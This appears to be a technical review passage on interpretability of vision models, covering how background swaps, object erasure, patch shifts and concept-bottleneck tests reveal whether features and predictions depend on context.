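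The position problem is probably smaller in CLIP than in DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) trained linear models to predict a patch's coordinates from its final token, using microscope images with no natural up or down. The predictions explained 12 percent of the variance in coordinates for CLIP and 76 percent for the DINOv2 model of the same size. Position could still affect a CLIP feature indirectly, for example by changing where the high-norm tokens appear.

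Changing position and context one at a time would separate their effects. Running the model on only the 169 shared patches, once with each crop's position vectors, would test position. The pixels and surroundings would be the same in both runs, so any change in the map beyond the shift itself would come from position. To test context, one could keep a single crop in place and replace only the 27 patches outside the shared region with patches from another photograph.

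Another option is to use a model without fixed positions. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained a small DINOv2 to use only the distances between patches, measured as if the image wrapped around at its edges. Their linear models could then no longer predict coordinates. A shift leaves those distances unchanged, so if a feature's map moved in this model, context would be the likely cause. However, the retrained model would need its own SAE, and its features might not match the original ones.

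### Context the score can't detect

Dividing each map by its total discards the strength of the activation. If a snout feature activates at the same patches in both crops, but at 10 in one and 2 in the other, the distance is zero, even though the feature lost 80 percent of its activation when only the snout's surroundings and position changed.

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a comparison of ways to score predictions of where people look in images, uses a version of the distance that adds a charge for unequal totals:

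$$\min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij} + \Big|\sum_i P_i - \sum_j Q_j\Big| \max_{i,j} d_{ij}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two maps, $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. To apply this to features, one could divide both maps by the first map's total, which keeps the difference in strength. But this penalizes a change in strength heavily. In CLIP-B/16, a 20 percent drop in strength with no movement would score 0.18, enough to put the feature in the high-scoring group. It is clearer to report the movement and the ratio of the two totals separately.

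Features that fire evenly across an image cause a related problem. A feature for dim lighting might fire equally on every patch of a dark photograph. Its map would be flat in both crops, so it would score zero even though it describes the whole scene.

After a one-patch shift in CLIP-B/16, the two crops also still share 86 percent of their patches, and the new patches lie along the edges, where photographs rarely show their subject. Fel and colleagues describe a feature that fires on grass but stops when the rabbit in the image disappears. A small shift leaves the rabbit in view. If the activation stays on the same grass, the feature gets a low score for dependence on context, even though a crop of its hotspot would leave out the rabbit it depends on.

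Larger shifts help only a little. Ro and colleagues tested shifts of up to six patches in CLIP-L/14-336px, though they measured attention rather than feature scores. At six patches, 44 percent of each crop lies outside the shared region, yet attention to ordinary tokens moved by only 2.0 patches, compared with 1.5 after a one-patch shift. For high-norm tokens, the movement peaked at 6.9 patches and then fell to 5.5 as the shift grew, perhaps because the shared region had become smaller. Even at the largest shift, both crops would still contain an object in the middle of the photograph, such as a dog.

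The most direct check is to run the four-condition occlusion test on perhaps 50 features drawn at random from each group. If low-scoring features really are local, their hotspots alone should restore most of the activation. Until someone has done this for a given model, the score is better for choosing which features to examine first than for deciding which crops to trust. A high score is a good reason to compare a feature's map with the high-norm tokens before naming the feature, but low-scoring features still need the crop test.

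## Swapping backgrounds and erasing objects

Shifting the frame by one patch leaves most of the scene in place. Swapping the background changes far more, keeping only the object. Erasing removes the object and keeps the background. Either edit can affect a model's features for reasons unrelated to context, so each needs a control edit that disrupts the image about as much without changing the contextual cues.

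### How to build a swap

Suppose we want to know whether a model uses parks to recognise dogs. A swap takes five steps:

1. Cut a dog out of its photograph along its outline.
2. Collect photographs of two kinds of place, one where dogs usually appear and one where they don't.
3. Remove the main object from each photograph and fill the hole.
4. Paste the dog into both kinds of place at the same size and position, with the same blending.
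5. Compare the model's responses to the two pasted images.

The control is the dog pasted into another park. As in the experiments on people, it replaces the original photograph in the comparison, because pasting itself leaves faults such as rough edges and wrong lighting.

Step 3 can go wrong if something recognisable stays in the background. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, uses only natural backgrounds without detectable objects, so any detection must come from the pasted object. Filling the hole left by an erased object can also put evidence of that object back into the image. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) filled the hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided inpainting networks because a network trained on many images of insects on flowers might paint an insect into the hole.

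### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, a set of test images that later work on backgrounds often follows. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each, and comes in eight versions.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
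| Only-BG-T | Box filled with strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list |

The background gap is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, it ranged from 6.0 points for ResNet-50 to 13.6 points for MobileNet, a small network.

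Comparing two ResNet-50 models shows how much the control matters. One was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images of the nine classes.

| | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Drop from Original to Mixed-Rand | 19.9 points | 20.7 points |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

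The first network lost 13.9 of its 19.9 points as soon as the object was on any new background, even a suitable one, while the second lost 14.3 of its 20.7 points only when the class of the background changed. Without Mixed-Same, the two networks would seem to depend on backgrounds about equally.

The gap may still miss some use of the background. A new background of the same class can lack something useful in the original, such as the particular flower an insect was sitting on, and the effect of losing it would be counted as damage from pasting.

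Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a ResNet-50 needs the background to classify about 35 percent of the images correctly. This is probably too high, because they counted images that the network got right in Original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, without allowing for the effect of pasting itself. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0 percent on Original to 73.8 percent on Mixed-Same and 53.6 percent on Mixed-Rand, so it lost about 12 of the 32 points even when the new background came from the same class.

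They also measured a worst case. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one of the many backgrounds they tried made a network answer with the background's class. Even the most effective insect background, used alone, fooled the network on only 52 percent of the objects that weren't insects.

The control is still necessary for newer models. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) made 23,176 images of birds on land and water backgrounds. They measured the margin, the difference between a model's two highest class scores, in two versions of CLIP and in SigLIP. Switching between land and water moved the margin only 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as the control, which was switching to another background of the same type.

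### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested how well a model recognizes animals against new backgrounds in ordinary photographs, which pasted images can't show. The photographs came from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Because the camera doesn't move, pictures from one location have nearly the same background. The researchers trained the CNN Inception-v3 on pictures from 10 locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations.

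| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed much of the background and cut the error by more than half at both familiar and new locations. But even with crops, the error was more than twice as high at new locations, so distant background can't be the whole explanation. The crops still contained some background, and the locations also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The performance of object detectors dropped less at new locations, with average precision falling from about 77 to 71 percent.

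Beery and colleagues also show that a commercial recognition service identified cows in a pasture but missed others on a beach. This example consists of three photographs of different cows, so the animals change along with the background. Camera traps have the same limitation on a larger scale. Swapping the background keeps the animal the same but introduces pasting errors, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

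### Swapped backgrounds as training data

Training a model on images with swapped backgrounds can reduce its reliance on backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand, the background gap disappeared, with 71.3 percent accuracy on Mixed-Same and 71.5 percent on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy on the original photographs was 73.2 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for a network trained on those originals.

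Nearly all of that loss came from training on pasted images rather than from ignoring backgrounds. A network trained on Mixed-Same, where backgrounds remain informative, got only 75.0 percent on the original images.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated this remedy. A small network learns from a few hundred hand-labelled images which patches belong to the object. An inpainting network fills the holes left by removing the objects. During training, each object appears on randomly chosen backgrounds, with random changes to its size, position and angle.

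They tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. In the harder version, the training images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 was 33.4 percent accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With automated swapping and 287 hand-labelled images, it reached 92.2 percent. On a set of synthetic vehicle pictures, accuracy on the worst group rose from 9.5 to 87.2 percent.

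The Waterbirds test images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, which may favour a method that trains on pasted images. But on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures made by an image generator, swapping had the best result among the trained methods on nine of twelve measures.

The outlines mattered more than the method used to fill the holes. Outlines that missed parts of the bird did much more harm than outlines that were too large, probably because the missed parts stayed in the backgrounds, where the network learned to ignore them. Filling the holes with the average colour worked nearly as well as inpainting. Anyone swapping backgrounds for testing should also prefer a slightly oversized outline when removing the old object.

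Retraining changes the features along with the answers, so success doesn't reveal which of the original features used the background.

### Erasing the object and asking about it

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, ran the reverse test on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They took 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of images with everyday objects outlined, and used LaMa to erase every instance of one object from each, leaving the objects that usually accompany it. For example, they might erase a keyboard from a desk but leave the monitor and mouse. They then asked the models whether the erased object was in the image.

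A model might wrongly answer yes because of the scene, because it tends to say yes, or because the edit confused it. As a matched control, Mohammad and Younis asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the same edited image, such as a giraffe. The difference is the model's context reliance:

$$R = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{erased object}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{unrelated absent object})$$

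If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 for the keyboard and 0.05 for the giraffe, its reliance is 0.30. The average over 30 models was 0.274.

Some of this came from imperfect erasing. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 images, perhaps because of a shadow or a leftover edge. Without those images, average reliance fell to .228, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The lower figure is safer, but it may be slightly too low because detectors can also respond to context. Some of the 20 images may have contained no trace of the object, only a scene that strongly suggested it.

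Mohammad and Younis also tested two models on placebo edits, which erased pieces of background as large as the object without touching any labelled object. These edits changed the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no") by 0.32 to 0.41, while erasing the object changed them by 2.8 to 3.8. Inpainting alone therefore had little effect on the answers. But a placebo edit can't leave behind the shadow of an erased keyboard, so it doesn't replace the check for traces.

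### From edited images to ordinary photographs

A model's reliance on context in the edited images predicted fairly well how often it would make mistakes on unedited ones. Mohammad and Younis asked 18 models 558 questions about objects that a COCO photograph suggested but didn't contain. The rank correlation between reliance and the rate of wrong "yes" answers was .78, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. It was .77 after allowing for each model's general tendency to say yes. The unadjusted correlation rose to .89 when they left the images with traces out of the reliance measure.

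The method was developed on these same 18 models. The result was also weaker on DASH-B, a collection of web images chosen to make models report absent objects. The correlation across 30 models was .59 there, and the general tendency to say yes predicted errors better, at .70. For the nine models held out from development, reliance correlated at .80 with errors on DASH-B, but the correlation vanished after controlling for the tendency to say yes, though nine models are too few to settle the matter.

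Reliance predicted the order of the models much better than the size of their errors. Combined with each model's ordinary error rate, it predicted an average error of 37.0 percent on COCO questions that were mostly misleading, but the actual figure was 7.8 percent. On a similar test from OpenImages, another photograph collection, the prediction was 32.1 percent and the actual figure was 28.7 percent. Photographs from which the object was erased may suggest it more strongly than most photographs that never contained it. A large effect on edited images is therefore a reason to look for errors in ordinary ones, but it doesn't show how many there will be.

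### Why a whole-model gap doesn't identify features

A background gap summarises the effect of thousands of features. If a class score $s$ is a weighted sum of feature activations $a_j$, a new background changes it by

$$\Delta s = \sum_j w_j \,\Delta a_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$. Very different changes in the features can produce the same total.

Suppose that in one model, a snout feature with a weight of 1 drops from 10 to 7 when the dog moves from a lawn to a kitchen. In another, the snout feature stays at 10, but a lawn feature that also adds to the dog score with a weight of 1 drops from 3 to 0. Both dog scores fall by 3, so the models could have the same background gap even though only the first model's snout feature depends on the background.

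The lack of a gap is equally hard to interpret, because changes can cancel out or be too small to alter the answer. Mohammad and Younis found that swapping backgrounds in Waterbirds barely changed the accuracy of ten models, whereas Sahoo and colleagues found that such swaps changed the margin. Both studies included the same version of CLIP. A change in the margin affects accuracy only if the model's answer also changes.

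Separate features can handle objects and backgrounds. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) trained one CNN on objects and another on backgrounds. Units in the object network responded to things like dog faces. Units in the background network responded to scenery that several classes shared, such as an outdoor view common to jetties, viaducts and space shuttles. Because these features came from separate networks, the result doesn't show how an ordinary network divides its features between objects and backgrounds.

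A feature can also respond to the background without affecting the model's answer, so the two effects need separate tests. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that, when edited, would change a classifier's answer from "freight car" to "passenger car" or back. The dominant feature by activation, labelled "trains", gave no information about that choice, but editing one labelled "tracks" could reverse it.

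### Swaps for a single feature

Measurements inside the object test features more directly. The 2026 study *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* compared the vectors at an object's patches with and without the background. Their average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. If the vectors kept the same length, they changed by 93 percent of that length in LLaVA and 80 percent in InternVL.

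Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, averaged the vectors inside an object's outline and used the average to search for other objects of the same category. When they replaced everything outside the outline with grey, ten models kept between 28 and 67 percent of their search accuracy. A large CNN kept 66 percent, so the loss doesn't require attention. On average, the models kept 20 percent of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80 percent for the largest third.

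These figures all come from removing the background, not swapping it, so artefacts from the fill may explain part of the change. In Meivar and Avidan's failed searches, the object's vector had moved towards the vectors of objects on plain backgrounds. But they found that replacing the background with a different real scene also changed the vector, so the grey fill can't be the whole explanation. The results suggest that an object's tokens contain a good deal of information about their surroundings, but a particular feature may not depend on it.

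Testing one feature requires swapping the object as well as the background. These are invented activations for three features, measured as the highest value anywhere in the image:

| Image | Snout feature | Lawn feature | "Dog on grass" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph of a dog on a lawn | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog pasted onto another lawn | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Dog pasted onto a kitchen floor | 7.5 | 0 | 2 |
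| Suitcase pasted onto another lawn | 0.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Suitcase pasted onto a kitchen floor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Let $O$ be the dog, $O'$ the suitcase, $S$ the new lawn and $S'$ the kitchen. The two effects are

$$\text{background effect} = a(O,S) - a(O,S'), \qquad \text{object effect} = a(O,S) - a(O',S)$$

For the snout feature, the background effect is 0.5 and the object effect is 7.5. Comparing the kitchen image with the original photograph would have given a background effect of 2.5, but most of that would have come from pasting. The lawn feature has a background effect of 9 and no object effect. The third feature has effects of 6 and 7, and its interaction is $8 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 5$, so it responds mostly to the combination of object and background.

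The details of the measurement matter:

- Keep the object in the same position relative to the patch grid, so that its patches contain the same pixels in every image.
- For a feature that fires on the object, also record its activation at patches that lie entirely inside the outline. Patches on the edge contain some of the new background.
- Use several backgrounds of each kind. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object, so a single unusual place gives an incomplete picture.
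- When estimating uncertainty, resample whole objects, as Sahoo and colleagues did with their birds. Four images made from one dog are not four independent tests.

Erasing works better than pasting for features that activate around an object, such as the ones Fel and colleagues found around rabbits. Suppose such a feature has an activation of 8 on the grass. If erasing the rabbit and filling the gap lowers the activation to 0, but doing the same to a rabbit-sized patch of grass elsewhere lowers it only to 7.5, the rabbit probably caused the activation. The experimenter should also check for a leftover shadow or ear, and measure the activation away from both filled areas.

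Swapping the background behind a dog can't show that a feature is local, because the whole dog stays in the picture. To test whether a snout feature depends on the eyes and ears, researchers still have to crop or cover parts of the dog.

### When using the background is a mistake

A background gap shows that a model uses the background, but not whether it should. Xiao and colleagues note that context can be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted.

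Suppose a blurry picture shows a brown animal on a beach. Its appearance favours a cow over a dog by 4 to 1, but dogs outnumber cows on beaches by 50 to 1. The combined odds favour a dog by about 12 to 1, so "dog" is the sensible answer even if the animal turns out to be a cow. If the picture is sharp and the animal's appearance favours a cow by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds are 200 to 1 for a cow. A model that still labels the animal a dog is giving the beach too much weight.

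How much a model should rely on the background also depends on where people use the model. If bobcats often pass one camera trap, the background there is evidence for a bobcat, but the same rocks and bushes at a new location may not be. Mixed-Rand removes the connection between background and class, so relying on the background can only hurt accuracy. A test like this measures how much accuracy a model would lose if that connection broke, which matters most when someone plans to use the model in unfamiliar places.

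It is often reasonable for a feature to depend on context. For example, the rest of the picture can show whether brown fur belongs to a dog or a coat. Labeling such a feature "brown fur" because the crop shows only fur would be a mistake.

Some tasks allow little guessing from the scene. Mohammad and Younis give the example of a model that checks whether a building has the required safety equipment. A corridor with an empty bracket on the wall strongly suggests a fire extinguisher, but a model that reports one has failed to detect that the extinguisher is missing, which is the purpose of the inspection.

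## From a feature's label to an explanation of a decision

Suppose the building inspection model approves a corridor and lists "fire extinguisher present" as the reason. If it inferred the extinguisher from an empty bracket, the reason is false, and the reader could not tell from the wording. The same problem can arise whenever someone explains a prediction with a named concept, because the name suggests that the model detected the thing itself, when it may have inferred it from other parts of the image.

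The error is harder to notice when the prediction is correct. A model might recognise a bird species by its head, infer the usual tail colour for that species, and then list the tail colour as a reason for its answer. That explanation is circular, and it would be wrong about any bird with an unusual tail.

### Concept bottleneck models

Some models have explanations of this kind built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the prediction as

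$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept values, such as "bone spurs", and $f$ turns those values into an answer, such as the severity of arthritis. If the answer is wrong, a doctor can look for the mistaken concept value and correct it.

A concept bottleneck model lets the image affect the answer only through the concept values, but it doesn't ensure that each value comes from the part of the image that the concept names. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes. When they used integrated gradients to trace "wing pattern" back to the pixels, the resulting map covered the whole bird. For "leg color", three attribution methods all missed the leg.

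These results are example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing attribution methods may not suit such models. But the dataset gives a reason to expect them. All training photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, so a photograph in which a branch hides the legs still has a label for leg colour. The model can get that label right only by using something other than the legs.

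An experiment with X-rays shows that a concept value can also contain information its name doesn't cover. Margeloiu and colleagues kept only one of ten clinical concepts and measured how well a model could grade arthritis from it. For one concept, a predictor given the true value had a typical error of 0.80. A bottleneck model that estimated the value had an error of only 0.44 when $f$ and $g$ were trained together, so its estimate must have included other information about the disease. Training them separately gave an error of 0.79, which suggests that separate training largely prevents this. Separate training didn't fix the attribution maps, though, which covered the whole bird with either method. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues more generally that a value can predict a concept well and still encode other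 information.

### Covering the part that a concept names

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested the same question by changing the images. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to predict the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its prediction of the concept.

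One test compared the effect of blacking out a concept's region with the effect of blacking out an unrelated concept's region. The table gives the average change in the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. ProbCBM is a newer type of bottleneck model that also represents uncertainty about each concept.

| Images | Model | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of squares and triangles | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
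| Birds (CUB) | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB) | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the bird photographs, covering the named part had barely more effect than covering another part. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the tail was covered. The black fill may have caused some of the change in both columns, although Raman and colleagues confirmed their results with a mean-colour fill. If the fill caused all of the 0.107 change from covering another part, the named part would account for only 0.006.

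ProbCBM's predictions changed less, no matter what was covered. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model whose prediction hardly changes when the named object is covered is probably inferring the object from something else.

Raman and colleagues used the drawings to test whether locality can fail even when the surrounding shapes carry no useful information. Each shape was independent of the others, so a triangle on the left gave no clue about the shape on the right. In a seven-layer network, the most disruptive change their search found outside a shape's region moved the predictions by the full range, from 0 to 1, but covering an unrelated shape moved them by only 0.052. Like a receptive field, the search result therefore shows that distant pixels can affect the prediction, but not that they usually do.

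In real photographs, concepts do give clues about one another. Raman and colleagues prove that a model can then predict a concept accurately without looking at it. Suppose there are $s$ clues, each present in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and each clue predicts the concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Some predictor that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

$$\epsilon \leq \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

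The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30 percent of photographs and are right 95 percent of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.08$. A model could therefore name the tail colour correctly in about 92 percent of photographs while ignoring the tail, so high accuracy on a concept is no evidence that the model uses the right part of the image.

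Covering the tail is a limited test, because a hidden tail still has a colour and guessing it from the head is reasonable. Changing the tail's colour is a stricter test, because the correct colour then differs from the one the rest of the bird suggests. *SUB* (2025) provides 38,400 generated images for such tests, each showing a known species with one attribute replaced.

### Concepts that remain after their pixels are erased

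If models infer concepts from context, a concept should remain in the model's internal vector after someone erases it from the picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens, in a study of CLIP and two CNNs, ResNet18 and VGG19.

The vector for a concept such as "sea", $c$, is the average of CLIP's text vectors for captions that mention it. The concept's strength in an image is the cosine similarity between $c$ and the image's vector, $z$. For the CNNs, a linear map first translates the image's vector into CLIP's space.

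Canizales and colleagues then used a diffusion model, an image generator that can edit a photograph from written instructions, to remove concepts from the pixels. For example, they removed the sea and freight from pictures of ships, and the driver and parking area from pictures of cars. The edits filled the removed areas with white, or sometimes replaced the sea with dirt or grass. The vision models still gave 96 percent of the edited images their original class, and the erased concepts still had positive strengths. They conclude that vision encoders may infer concepts from contextual cues.

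The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The ship was still in the picture, so it isn't surprising that the models still recognised a ship. Canizales and colleagues don't give the number of edited images or the strengths before and after editing. A fall from 0.30 to 0.02 would count as persistence, even though the concept would have lost nearly all its strength. Concepts with no obvious connection to an image can also have positive strengths. In satellite images of farmland, "fairy" and "coal" did, and they were among the most widely applicable explanations of CLIP's answers.

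Traces of the erased content could explain some of the result. An edit might leave a strip of water along the hull or a reflection on its side. Mohammad and Younis used an object detector to look for such traces, but Canizales and colleagues report no similar check.

The ship itself could also produce a positive strength for "sea". CLIP learned from captions, where ships and the sea often appear together, so the vector for "sea" probably points partly towards ships. A ship on a white background could then score above zero even if the model had inferred nothing about water.

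Three more measurements would help separate these explanations. The first is the strength of "sea" in the original photograph, which would show how much the edit removed. The second is its strength in photographs of ships in dry dock, where there are no traces of water. The third is its strength after the ship is also erased from the edited picture. If "sea" then drops to the level of an unrelated concept, the ship probably produced the remaining strength. If it doesn't, leftover traces are more likely.

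### Describing a concept relative to its surroundings

Using a single vector for "sea" or "cat" hides any differences in how a model represents the concept in different scenes. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, calculate a separate vector for each image instead. Someone first outlines the object. An optimizer then finds the weights that best reproduce the outline from the activation maps of one layer:

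$$v = \arg\min_v \; \mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_k v_k A_k(x),\ m\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the map of unit $k$ on image $x$, $m$ is the outlined region, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. The weights $v$, called the local concept embedding, describe what separates this object from everything else in this image, so they can change when the surroundings change.

Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a sofa. Both may be fluffy, so the cat's embedding might amount to "fluffy minus sofa". If the cat is next to a dog, the embedding might be "fluffy minus dog". A unit with a large negative weight in the first picture helps to rule out the sofa and may have no relation to cats in general.

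The embeddings for cars formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In one layer of the object detector DETR, the embeddings for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. When the embeddings were used to search for images similar to a picture of people playing baseball, the search returned people doing other sports, such as skiing, so the embedding seems to have captured the activity more than the stadium.

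We shouldn't expect an embedding from one image to work on others. Two embeddings could also differ because of the objects rather than their surroundings, so a controlled comparison would paste the same cat into both scenes. Like a probe, the embedding shows what information a layer contains, not whether the model uses it.

### Activation and effect on the output

A feature can fire strongly and have little effect on the answer. If the final layer is linear and reads the feature directly, the feature's contribution to the score for class $c$ is its activation $a_j$ times its weight $w_{j,c}$ for that class. For an SAE feature, the weight is the same dot product as in Fel and colleagues' importance measure. Because the model chooses the class with the highest score, the contribution to the difference between two classes is usually more informative than the contribution to one. These are invented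 numbers for a photograph of a dog on a lawn:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "sheep" | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "dog" minus "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 5 |
| Lawn | 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | −2.25 |

The lawn feature fires more than twice as strongly as the snout feature and adds 4.5 to the dog score. But it adds even more to the sheep score, so it makes the model less likely to choose "dog".

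In earlier layers, a feature affects the answer through everything that comes after it, so a linear readout isn't enough. The experimenter can instead remove the feature and run the remaining layers:

$$E_j = s(h) - s(h - a_j d_j)$$

Here $h$ is a token's vector, $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $s$ is the class score or the difference between two scores. For a patch feature, the subtraction should cover every patch where the feature fires.

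Removing a feature can underestimate its importance if another feature has the same effect on the output. Removal can also overestimate importance, as zeroing did for registers, so the test is worth repeating with the feature's average activation in place of zero. Overlapping directions cause a different error. If "sea" points partly towards "ship", subtracting "sea" also lowers the ship score, even if water did not contribute to the answer.

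*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests a method that hides concepts to measure how much a classifier relies on them. To give the test a known answer, the experiment planted a shortcut in the training data and made it available at eleven rates from 0 to 100 percent. As the classifiers came to prefer the shortcut, the measured influence of the real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

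### When the hotspot is on the background

A hotspot on the background does not prove that the model relied on the background. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such a hotspot becomes part of a polished explanation. Its system gives a language model the results of Concept Relevance Propagation and has it write a summary. In one example, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a lizard "American chameleon". One of the five concepts listed was "elongated green leaves or stems", which had a relevance of 21.29 percent and a hotspot on the surrounding foliage. The summary presents the foliage as evidence for the label on the grounds that it is the animal's natural habitat.

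Relevance is better evidence than activation because it starts from the model's output. But the five percentages add up to 100, so 21.29 percent is the foliage's share among the five concepts, not of the whole prediction. The habitat explanation comes from the language model, whose instructions include a category for things that commonly appear with the predicted object. In another example, the hotspot of a concept named "wooden cylindrical objects" fell on French fries, and the system explained that fries often accompany cheeseburgers. Neither this explanation nor the habitat one was tested on the classifier.

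The conclusion about the foliage could be wrong, because the feature may fire there in response to the lizard, as "Elsewhere" features do around other animals. One can test this by erasing the lizard and comparing the result with a control image in which an equally large patch of leaves is erased instead.

Even a feature that does respond to leaves may not affect the model's answer, so the next step is to remove the feature without changing the picture. Suppose the score for "American chameleon" falls from 12 to 11.8 and the next-highest score stays at 7. The accurate explanation is that a leaf feature fired on the background but had almost no effect on the choice. To find out whether the model used the foliage through other features, the experimenter would also have to swap the background and measure how the scores change.

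### When the hotspot is on the object

Conversely, a hotspot on the object doesn't show that the model ignored the background. By the later layers, the vectors at the object's position can contain information from its surroundings, and *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) provides evidence that this information affects the answer.

They ran a model on a photograph and on a matched version without some cue, such as the background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at the cue's location with those from the version without it, then ran the remaining layers. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

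$$W_l = \frac{s(x) - s_l}{s(x) - s(x')}$$

where $s(x)$ is the class score on the original, $s(x')$ is the score without the cue, and $s_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. If the background raises a score from 6 to 10, and a replacement in an early layer brings it back to 6.4, then $W$ is 0.9. If a replacement in a late layer brings it only to 9.6, $W$ is 0.1, and most of the background's effect no longer depends on the vectors at the background's own location.

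On Waterbirds, where the cue was the background, $W$ fell to a low level and stayed there in 91 percent of cases for ResNet-50 and 93 percent for a vision transformer. The drop typically came about 60 percent of the way through the network. Some drop is inevitable in a transformer that reads its answer from the class token, because replacing patch tokens after the last layer can't change the answer. ResNet-50 has no class token, so the background's effect must have moved to positions on or next to the bird. A hotspot there could reflect the water as well as the bird. Wang and Lu included only images where removing the cue clearly lowered the score, so their figures don't show how often models use the background.

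Whether a model relies on the object or the background depends partly on its training data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) varied the evidence from the object and from a shortcut separately. A ResNet-18 relied mostly on the object when the background was only weakly correlated with the label in training, but the background increasingly dominated when the correlation was high.

A background swap can correct the mistaken conclusion if the experimenter records both the feature's activation on the object and the model's answer. In the earlier invented example, the snout feature fell only from 8 to 7.5 when the dog's background changed from a new lawn to a kitchen. If the dog score's lead over the next class falls from 5 to 1 in the same swap, the lawn probably influenced the answer through other features.

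If the snout feature falls from 8 to 3 instead, it may have passed on the background's influence. To measure how much, the experimenter can run the lawn picture again with the snout feature set to 3, its kitchen value, and everything else in that layer unchanged. If the lead falls from 5 to 2, changing this one feature reproduces three of the four points lost in the swap, even though its hotspot stayed on the dog.

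## Writing an explanation and testing its predictions

Anyone who labels a feature "dog snout" predicts that it will fire on snouts in photographs not used to choose the label, and that it will stay inactive when there is no snout. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual way to check such predictions for language models. One model writes a description from texts that activate the feature, and another uses the description to predict activations on new texts. Researchers can also generate new inputs from the description and measure whether those inputs activate the feature. Both checks also work for images.

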